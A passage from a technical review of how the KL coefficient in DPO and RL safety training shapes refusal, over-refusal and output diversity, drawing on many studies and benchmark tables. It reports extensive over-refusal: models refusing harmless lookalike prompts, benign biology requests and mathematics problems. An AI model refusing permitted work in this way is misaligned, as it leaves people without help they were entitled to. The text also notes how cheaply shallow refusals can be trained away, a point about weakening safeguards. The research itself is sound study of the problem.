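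Eliminating refusals takes even less KL divergence. A model that refuses a prompt 5% of the time can stop refusing it entirely with a divergence of 0.05 nats, whether the prompt is harmless or harmful.

The penalty is low partly because a response can commit to refusing in its first few tokens, for instance by opening with "I cannot". If the first token determines whether the model refuses, all 2.65 nats arise there, and the model can then continue exactly as the reference would after the same opening. Averaged over a 200-token response, that is about 0.013 nats per token. If the training code averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, the penalty at a beta of 0.1 drops from 0.265 points of reward to about 0.0013.

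Measurements support this. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, compared safety-trained models with their starting points on harmful requests and found that DPO had mainly changed the first few tokens. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured next-token entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 1.16 in harmful responses and 0.48 in refusals of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), where it was low from the start.

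### Constraints on the early tokens

Since so much depends on the opening, a developer can constrain it more tightly than the rest of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They wanted to stop later fine-tuning from erasing a model's refusals of harmful requests, and gave each token position t its own coefficient. The loss for a token in the new training data is

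−(2/β_t) × ln σ( β_t × ln( P(y_t)/Q(y_t) ) )

where Q is the safety-trained model before the new fine-tuning. As with the ordinary beta, a higher value holds the model closer to the reference. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by 2σ(−β_t × ln(P/Q)). That weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference.

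The team set the coefficient at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, its weight is 0.02 at a coefficient of 2 and 0.89 at 0.1. Learning therefore almost stops for such a token in positions two to five, but continues nearly unchanged in later positions.

The same idea could limit over-refusal in preference training. In the cleaning-products example with d at +0.3, suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses. With an overall beta of 0.05, multiplying the penalty on that token by ten raises its effective beta to 0.5 and lowers the optimal refusal rate from 95.5% to 8.8%. But the larger penalty would slow the learning of justified refusals by as much, and it would preserve any over-refusal already present in the reference model.

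*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does not measure refusals, but it tests a related constraint on confident hallucinations, which are false answers given with high confidence. Its method, BDM-DPO, caps the margin that training can create, and lowers the cap where the reference model is less certain. With standard DPO, lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the first-token margin from 3.79 to 4.07 and the number of confident hallucinations from 1,595 to 1,701, across 22,267 queries. A weaker penalty can therefore make first-token choices more extreme, although the effect was small for a fourfold cut in beta. BDM-DPO's results did not vary with beta.

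### The missing sweep

Testing the formula directly would require training copies of one reference model on the same data, each at a different beta, and measuring how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless prompts. Searches of the preprint literature found no such experiment.

Shen and colleagues come closest, with a sweep that measures safety but not over-refusal. Their method, SIRL, uses no safety labels. The model generates several responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and training rewards those with the lowest average entropy. Safety-trained models' responses have lower entropy when they refuse harmful requests, so this reward favours refusing such requests, which makes d positive. They varied the KL coefficient and measured how often the model withstood jailbreaks. They do not name the model in the sweep, but the results match those they report elsewhere for Llama 3.1 8B, which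 withstood 84.3% of jailbreaks before training. The last column, calculated from that baseline, shows how much the log-odds of withstanding an attack rose.

| Beta | Jailbreaks withstood (%) | Effect on general abilities | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6 | – | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3 | Best scores | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 99.1 | Maintained | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7 | Reasoning down 5.6 points, coding down 3.7 | 4.1 |

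Weakening the penalty strengthened the behaviour that the reward favoured, as the formula predicts. The formula makes the rise in log-odds proportional to 1/β, so lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0001 should have multiplied the rise by 100, but it only roughly quadrupled. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum at the lower betas, and averaging over many kinds of attack also hides changes on individual prompts.

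Shen and colleagues suspect that the losses in reasoning and coding at the lowest beta come from overfitting to refusals. They also saw models become more conservative on mathematics late in training, sometimes refusing harmless questions. A very low beta may therefore have caused over-refusal, but the sweep includes no refusal rates for harmless prompts that could confirm this.

When training in the same study rewarded high entropy instead, the share of jailbreaks that Llama withstood fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. With random rewards, it was almost unchanged at 85.2%. This fits the claim that the reward determines the direction of the change, but the reversed reward also worsened performance in mathematics and coding, so some of the lost safety may reflect a general decline.

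A DPO sweep would need to record the KL divergence as well as beta. Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that, at a fixed learning rate, the distance a model moves from its reference first rises and then falls as beta increases. Because beta also scales DPO's updates, a very small value leaves the model almost where it started. A developer who lowered beta into this range would weaken the penalty in theory but might see refusals return towards the reference's rate. The training loss would not show this, because runs with nearly identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence.

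### The same beta from different starting models

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) ran DPO with beta fixed at 0.1 on several models that had already gone through SFT. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a refusal ranked above a harmful response and 10,000 with a helpful answer ranked above an unnecessary refusal. They measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts.

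| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before → after DPO (%) | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO (%) | Change in odds of refusing: harmless, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 → 16.3 | 92.3 → 88.1 | −1%, −38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 → 17.9 | 92.8 → 86.1 | −25%, −52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 → 13.7 | 92.4 → 89.5 | −31%, −30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 → 31.3 | 92.8 → 96.2 | +62%, +96% |

The labels favoured refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, so the formula predicts the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt will move apart. Instead, both rates fell in three models and both rose in Llama. For Qwen2.5 7B, the odds of refusing fell by almost the same proportion on both kinds of prompt, as though training had weakened a general tendency to refuse. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns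 from one kind of prompt also affects how it responds to the other.

Each of these DPO results comes from a single run, and the automatic judge matched human verdicts on only 88.7% of a sample of responses. Zbib and colleagues also trained Llama twice at the same beta with an alternative set of harmless pairs, which compared two helpful answers. The runs differed in the order of the data file, and one model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts while the other refused 74.8%. The training software reshuffled the data anyway, so the file order may not be the cause. Because these two runs differed by 45 points, a difference between single runs at different values of beta could easily be noise.

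DPO can also remove over-refusal that SFT has introduced. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT. DPO reduced this to 11.0% and left refusals of harmful prompts at 100%. In the formula's terms, d/β averaged about −1.7 on the harmless prompts, so a high enough beta would have preserved much of the SFT model's over-refusal. The paper attributes the improvement to training that prefers refusals to harmful compliance, but that preference alone favours refusing, so it doesn't explain why the model answered more harmless requests.

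### The same beta with different labels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *SafeDPO*, that preference data can change refusals without any change in beta. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same SFT reference, source data and learning rate, and a beta of 0.1. The versions differed mainly in how they used the labels. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. Over-refusal includes partial refusals.

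| Training preference | Over-refusal on safe prompts (%) | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful response | 0 | 14.5 |
| More helpful response, omitting pairs where it is unsafe | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| More harmless response | 4 | 81.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

SafeDPO starts with helpfulness preferences, swaps the labels when only the preferred response is unsafe, and discards the pair when both are unsafe. This corresponds to giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity. If every answer to a prompt would be unsafe, d is infinite and the optimal model always refuses, whatever the value of beta. Beta still affects the choice between safe responses.

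Making a model safer does not always make it refuse more safe prompts. Kim and colleagues suggest that excluding unsafe responses completely makes the model cautious about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But their comparison also included P-SACPO, a publicly released model that another team had trained on the same data. It gave harmless responses to 84.5% of unsafe prompts and refused 1.2% of safe ones, so it did better on both measures than DPO on harmlessness labels.

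SafeDPO has a second strength setting, a safety margin Δ, which applies to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their weight in the gradient becomes β × σ(Δ − βG), where G is the log-ratio gap, and it falls to half its maximum when G reaches Δ/β. With Δ at 10 and beta at 0.1, as in the table, that is a gap of 100 nats. Without the margin, the weight is already at half its maximum when training starts. The margin therefore makes training keep pushing safe and unsafe responses apart for much longer.

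Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ does not change the optimum, because the optimal model already gives unsafe responses zero probability, but training with a Δ of 50 made responses less helpful. They tried values from 0 to 20 in their main safety tests but report over-refusal only for 10, so the results do not show how much of the 12.4% is due to Δ.

### More data and larger models

Adding training data is another way to increase preference pressure. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) expanded 2,949 dangerous requests with jailbreak templates to build a dataset called Egida. They collected each model's unsafe responses, paired them with safe ones and trained with DPO. They varied the number of examples, topics and attack styles, and the model family and size, but their main text does not give beta. To measure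 over-refusal, they searched for refusal phrases in replies to OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

Training on up to about 6,500 examples made attacks succeed 10 to 30 percentage points less often. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, but in Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the four, they rose to more than 20% at around 4,000 examples. The team used a learning rate ten times higher for the large models than for the small ones, but this does not by itself explain the jump, because Qwen2.5 72B had the same settings and did not show it.

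The team then trained two of the models on as many as 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate reached 35% on the main OR-Bench set and 70% on its hardest prompts. Qwen2.5 72B's rate stayed steady throughout, although it was trained on the same kind of safety data. The larger datasets included material from other sources, so their content changed along with their size.

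In every Egida pair, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, so nothing in the data directly rewarded answering a harmless request. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into the training set, but *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds harmless OR-Bench prompts to reinforcement learning and gives unnecessary refusals a reward near zero, which makes d negative on those prompts. The reward on them rose slightly during training, which suggests that the models avoided over-refusal. The researchers changed another setting and adjusted beta to keep the final divergence within bounds, so their results do not isolate the effect of beta.

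### Longer training and deeper refusals

Zhao and colleagues also trained their models on harmless requests. Their method, DOOR, replaces the DPO loss with two terms. One trains the model to refuse even when the reply begins with part of a harmful answer, and the other makes harmful answers less likely relative to the reference model. Unlike in DPO, the weight on refusals does not fade as the gap between safe and harmful responses grows.

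A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It divides each token's probability under a DPO-trained model by its probability under the reference and raises the ratio to the power 1/5, so a token that DPO made ten times as likely gets a weight of 1.6. This applies the tilted-reference formula to single tokens, with 5 as beta.

Beta was 0.5 for DPO and both versions of DOOR. The safety loss made up 20% of the total, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions made up the other 80%. The table shows the refusal rate on XSTest and the success rate of a prefilling attack, which supplies the start of a harmful answer.

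| Method | Llama 3 8B: attack success (%) | Llama 3 8B: XSTest refusals (%) | Gemma 2 2B: attack success (%) | Gemma 2 2B: XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 45.6 | 6.0 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 40.7 | 0.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.0 | 0.5 | 44.0 |

The refusal rates are useful mainly for comparing methods. Zhao and colleagues say they tested 350 safe prompts from XSTest, but the benchmark has only 250 safe prompts. If the other 100 were unsafe, some of the refusals were correct.

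DOOR withstood the attack better than DPO and refused fewer XSTest prompts. W-DOOR's extra emphasis on refusal tokens improved resistance a little more but raised refusals by more than 3 points. Zhao and colleagues think the model may have learned to switch to refusing after harmless openings, because their method inserts a random-length opening from a harmful answer, and a short opening may contain nothing harmful.

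Most of Gemma's improvement in resistance came in the first of ten passes through the data. Longer training did not increase over-refusal and often reduced it, even though the model had more time to change in response to the preferences. The harmless examples probably helped, since each pass also trained the model to answer.

Distance from the starting model did not reliably predict over-refusal. On harmful requests, W-DOOR moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did and changed tokens deeper into the response. Yet its XSTest refusal rate was lower than DPO's for Llama and almost the same for Gemma. The extra distance came largely from continuing to refuse after a harmful opening, which a model can learn without refusing more harmless requests. A KL penalty with a single beta limits the total distance, including changes like this one.

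## Over-refusal: how it is measured and what causes it

Published refusal rates are weak evidence about beta because they depend on which prompts the testers chose, what they counted as a refusal, and what system prompt or filter surrounded the model, as well as on training. Controlled experiments on the causes of over-refusal are more informative, and several point to the safety examples in the training data. These experiments mainly use SFT, which has no KL penalty, so beta cannot explain the over-refusal they produced.

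### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word in its harmless sense, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a sensitive term or the private details of a fictional character. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, which are minimal edits of the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These show whether a model does well on the safe prompts only because it answers everything.

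Two annotators read each response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest doing something else. Partial refusal mixes the two, such as an objection to "killing time" at an airport followed by a list of ways to pass the time there.

| Model | Full refusals of safe prompts (%) | Partial refusals (%) |
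|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its total refusal rate from 59.6% to 29.6% without changing its weights. More than half of the remaining refusals were partial, and a test that counted only full refusals would have missed them. Mistral had a low refusal rate without a system prompt, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts, so the low rate did not reflect good judgement.

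XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts. They built a much larger test automatically. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each as five prompts that sound risky but are safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt really was safe. The test has 80,000 safe prompts, with 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

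The researchers detected refusals in the full set by searching for keywords, and used GPT-4 to judge responses to the hard subset and the harmful prompts. The two methods gave similar results on samples, differing by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another.

Selecting prompts because models refused them inflates the refusal rate. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set but 99.8% of the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a guide to normal use. The selection may also have picked out harmful prompts. The team estimated that if 10% of the rewritten prompts had been harmful, 1.8% would still be harmful after the vote. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. This is an upper estimate, because the true share before the vote was below 10%. But models are most likely to refuse the harmful prompts, so some refusals in the hard subset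 are probably correct.

Measured refusal rates depend a lot on the choice of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) describes a test of prompts near models' boundary between refusing and answering. On average, models refused these prompts much more often than those in OR-Bench's pool.

Conversations are harder to judge than single prompts. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended XSTest to 340 safe prompts and labelled the responses by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, Llama 3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. A companion multi-turn test has 30 scenarios, such as a fantasy game, each with 20 prompts that are acceptable within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these prompts, and even DeepSeek-R1 complied with only a little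 over 60% on average. But after the first turn, the model received only the new prompt and up to four of its own earlier replies. It may have lost the information that made the request acceptable, so some of these refusals were reasonable.

### Safety and over-refusal across models

The best-known result from OR-Bench is that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, by how often they refused harmful prompts and by how often they refused the benchmark's hard safe prompts. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

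Successive versions of the same product often show this trade-off. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard safe prompts in its March 2023 version and 12.7% in its January 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Google's Gemini Pro refused 9.7% of the hard safe prompts in version 1.0 and 88.0% in version 1.5, while becoming much better at refusing harmful ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 96.0% of the hard safe prompts in version 2, 37.7% in version 3 and 3.0% in version 3.1, but it also answered more harmful prompts as its over-refusal fell.

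A correlation like this would appear even if every model were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and they differed only in how readily they refused. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made this readiness adjustable by training Llama 3 8B to begin every response with a marker that signals either a refusal or an answer. During generation, the user sets how probable the refusal marker must be before the model produces it. Lowering this threshold increases both justified and unjustified refusals without changing the weights.

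Reducing over-refusal without losing safety requires widening the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. In the refusal-odds formula, a lower beta does this only if refusing already earns more reward than answering on the harmful prompts, and less on the harmless ones. The OR-Bench correlation can't show what a lower beta would do to any one model, because the 32 models also differ in size, data and training method.

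### Refusals of biological research in 2026

More recent figures come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models refuse requests for help with protein design. It has 47 tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the target protein. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin under strict US controls in the dual-use version.

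In May 2026, the researchers collected five responses to each prompt from 19 models, and three language models judged the responses. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, because the prompts ask for practical help in making something more harmful and mention no protective purpose. The table shows what percentage of some models' responses were refusals.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Should refuse |
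|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

The benign and dual-use columns count both direct refusals and responses that deflect the request. The paper's supplement gives higher benign rates for some of the same models, probably because it also counts replies with no usable content. DeepSeek R1's rate is 11.9% in the supplement and 0.4% in the main results, and the supplement's rates for Opus 4.7 and Nova Pro are 78.3% and 0.4%. For a model that rarely refuses, the definition can affect the measured rate more than any part of its training.

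### Why refusal rates misrank models

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test, but it refused almost as often for harmless targets as for dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination by subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate. Kimi scores 0.04. Grok 4.20 has the best score, 0.79, although it ranks seventh by overall refusals.

On the same measure, the discrimination score fell from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of them were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals could not improve on its results for those prompts.

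This scoring counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable. The prompts are still framed as ordinary research, and a protein that binds a toxin could be the first step towards a treatment. If the 15 should-refuse prompts replace the dual-use ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. The ranking therefore depends on a policy judgement about how much a model should help with dual-use research.

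Refusal rates also don't show when a model answers only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few dual-use prompts, but 64.3% of its responses to such prompts left out substantial parts of the answer and added warnings. Half of the 18 leading models tested showed some version of this pattern. Weidener and colleagues did not assess whether the partial answers contained anything dangerous, so the pattern could reflect either good judgement or a safety failure.

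### Filters and policies

RefusalBench tests a provider's service, which may include filters as well as a model. On the should-refuse prompts, every refusal recorded for the four Claude models came from a content filter in Anthropic's service. In the main test, 99.8% of their refusals cited safety policy as the reason, which suggests that the refusals were a few standard messages rather than case-by-case explanations.

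Weidener and colleagues also tried four different system prompts on five of the models. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that works independently of the system prompt would produce the stability seen in the Claude models. The rise in benign refusals from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could therefore come from a change to a filter, a change in training or both.

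Some of the refusals look like deliberate policy. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could act on the results, and refusal rates broadly rose with that ranking. A provider may accept refusing many harmless requests in a field where answering a single dangerous one could be catastrophic.

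System prompts had a large effect in OR-Bench too. When Cui and colleagues instructed models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, so it became worse at telling them apart. Mistral Large became better at it, refusing about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones. Most of the jailbreak defences they tested also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

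### Harmless cues that trigger refusals

A controlled test has to start from one model and change only its training. Jain and colleagues say developers usually adjust refusal rates by changing the share of refusals in the SFT data. They think too many refusals in the post-training data most likely caused Llama 2's over-refusal. In their early experiments, DPO did not produce the refusal behaviour they wanted unless the model had first learned it through SFT.

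*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) varies the pressure to refuse and proposes a reason for the side effects. The training loss is

α × (loss on refusing harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless prompts)

so a higher α means more safety pressure. Unlike beta, α doesn't hold the model near a reference.

A harmful training prompt usually contains much harmless language. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the ideas of creating a video and asking for help. A model that learns to refuse the whole prompt may also associate these harmless parts with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

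To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then paraphrased the result at three levels, each further from the original. In this example, the last level was a general question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows how often the models refused these harmless prompts.

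| Model and harmless test prompts | Before training (%) | α = 0.2 (%) | α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, closest to the harmful prompts | 3.6 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3, loosest paraphrases | 2.0 | 45.4 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2, closest to the harmful prompts | 22.2 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| Llama 2, loosest paraphrases | 3.2 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

Giving refusals more weight in training increased over-refusal in both the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, most strongly on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version, modified to refuse very little. The Llama 2 model was trained with a variant of SFT in which the reply begins with a few compliant words and then refuses.

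Setting α to 1 also removes all training on harmless prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure to refuse. The model might over-refuse because it was trained more on refusing, because it was no longer trained on answering, or both. The experiment also tested only two values of α, so it can't show whether over-refusal rises steadily or jumps at some point. In the DPO experiments with the Egida data, adding more safety pairs sharply increased over-refusal in Llama but not in the largest Qwen model, so the effect of adding them varies between models.

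Xue and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations and found that ordinary user questions the trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation, although the similarity could also result from some other feature that refused questions share.

Their remedy is to use the triggers themselves as the harmless training examples, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

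| Model and harmless training data | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, triggers | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, triggers | 28.5 | 3.2 |

Llama 3 refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems with Alpaca as the harmless data, but only 1.0% with the triggers. However, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Over-refusal also stayed well above its level before safety training, contrary to the paper's claim that the method brings it below that level. Llama 3 still refused 59.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

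### Refusal statements and rationales

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. A typical refusal opens with an apology and a statement such as "I can't help with that", then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the opening statement from the explanation, which they call the rationale. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the answers to the harmful requests.

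The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, and the openly harmful ones come from MaliciousInstruct. A language model judged the responses, and partial refusals of harmless prompts did not count as answers.

| Answers to harmful training prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered (%) | Mistral 7B: harmless answered (%) | Mistral 7B: harmful answered (%) |
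|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Rationale that names the request | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Dropping the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal. Rationales specific to the request, such as an explanation that counterfeiting money is illegal, worked better than general ones about "this kind of behavior". Safety fell by 3 to 8 percentage points on these direct requests. On four tests that included jailbreaks, the models trained only on rationales complied about as often as those trained on complete refusals (20% versus 21% for Llama, and 15% versus 16% for Mistral).

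The refusal statement's position also mattered, since moving it from the beginning of the answer to the end raised Llama's compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%. A few opening tokens can determine whether a model refuses, so a fixed opening gives it an easy pattern to learn. Kim and Kim also found that models trained with the statement had more confident first-token predictions on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them.

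The wording of refusals explains only part of over-refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statement before each rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, little better than with the refusal statement. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements raised the figure to 55%. Any repeated opening seems to help the model connect surface features of a prompt with the type of response that follows.

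In a further experiment, they added the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with most other groups of prompts barely changed. The results for "money" are less clear. Compliance with harmless money prompts fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was a different word, and to 36% when it was "money". Each word had 50 test prompts, so the 6-point difference between those two results is only three prompts.

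Rationale-only training makes refusals harder to measure. A reply that explains why blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous may contain no phrase such as "I cannot", so a keyword search would count it as compliance. Tests of such models need a judge that reads the whole response. For a user who makes a harmful request, there is little difference between an explicit refusal and an explanation of this kind, since neither gives the instructions.

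### Refusal margins

Over-refusal can grow even when every training label is correct. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with a quantity they call the refusal preference margin. For a harmless prompt, it is

ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer)

for one particular refusal and one particular answer. The margin is negative when the model prefers to answer and positive when it prefers to refuse.

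A training step on harmful prompts also changes the margin on harmless ones, because all prompts share the same weights. For a small step, the change is approximately

learning rate × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here g_harmful is the gradient from refusing the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients that would come from refusing and from answering the harmless prompt. The dot product is large when two gradients point in similar directions. Learning to refuse harmful prompts therefore raises the margin if g_harmful has a larger dot product with the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt than with the gradient for answering it.

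Small effects can add up. Suppose a model is 19 times as likely to give the helpful answer as the refusal, which makes the margin −2.94. If each training step on harmful prompts raised the margin by 0.03, the refusal would become more likely than the helpful answer after 99 steps, unless other training counteracted the increase.

Chen and colleagues found that different harmful prompts produced very similar gradients in Llama 2 7B, so their effects accumulate. They attribute the similarity partly to how repetitive refusals are, which fits Kim and Kim's results on fixed openings. Ordinary harmless prompts produced more varied gradients. The gradients from harmful prompts were also closer to those for refusing harmless prompts that look harmful than to those for answering them, which meets the formula's condition for the margin to rise.

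Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, identifies the ten main directions in the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for harmless lookalikes. A second loss pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes apart. The updates from harmful prompts stay at full strength, because they feared that weakening them would reduce justified refusals. The pull in the formula therefore remains, and GOAL only prevents the harmless examples from adding to movement in the same directions.

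The training data contained 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. OKTest, in the table below, is also a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, but none of its prompts were used in training. The safety score combines results from four sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and training | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | OKTest prompts answered (%) | Safety score (%) |
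|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 26.5 | 76.0 | 99.8 |
| Same, SFT | 66.0 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Same, GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 62.3 | 64.0 | 97.5 |
| Same, SFT | 58.1 | 74.7 | 97.7 |
| Same, GOAL | 70.1 | 87.3 | 98.8 |

For Llama, most of the improvement came from ordinary SFT on the same kinds of examples, and GOAL added to it. Llama's safety score ended about 1 point below the original model's. Gemma improved on both over-refusal and safety. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, no score fell by more than 0.71 points. Each half of the method helped on its own, but less than the two together.

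The margin analysis suggests a limit to how much a KL penalty can reduce over-refusal. Training code normally computes the penalty only on prompts in the training set. If that set includes few harmless lookalikes, updates on other prompts can shift the margin on lookalikes through the shared weights without any direct penalty. A higher beta may still slow this drift by restricting updates on the harmful prompts, but it would also slow the learning of justified refusals. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training set applies the penalty to them and, if they are labeled correctly, trains the model to answer them.

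## Beta and the diversity of outputs

A weak KL penalty lets a model concentrate on the outputs that get the most reward, so in theory lowering beta makes its outputs more alike. Experiments only partly support this. In several, a stronger penalty preserved variety, but in the best-known sweep it reduced variety. The loss in accuracy also differs greatly between tasks, and the results depend on what researchers count as diversity.

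### Four meanings of diversity

Per-input diversity is how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other. It is low if, for example, the model always summarises a given post in the same way. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured it by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring the variety of each set and averaging the scores. They also measured diversity across inputs, by taking one response to each prompt and scoring the variety of the whole collection. This is low if the model writes every summary in the same style.

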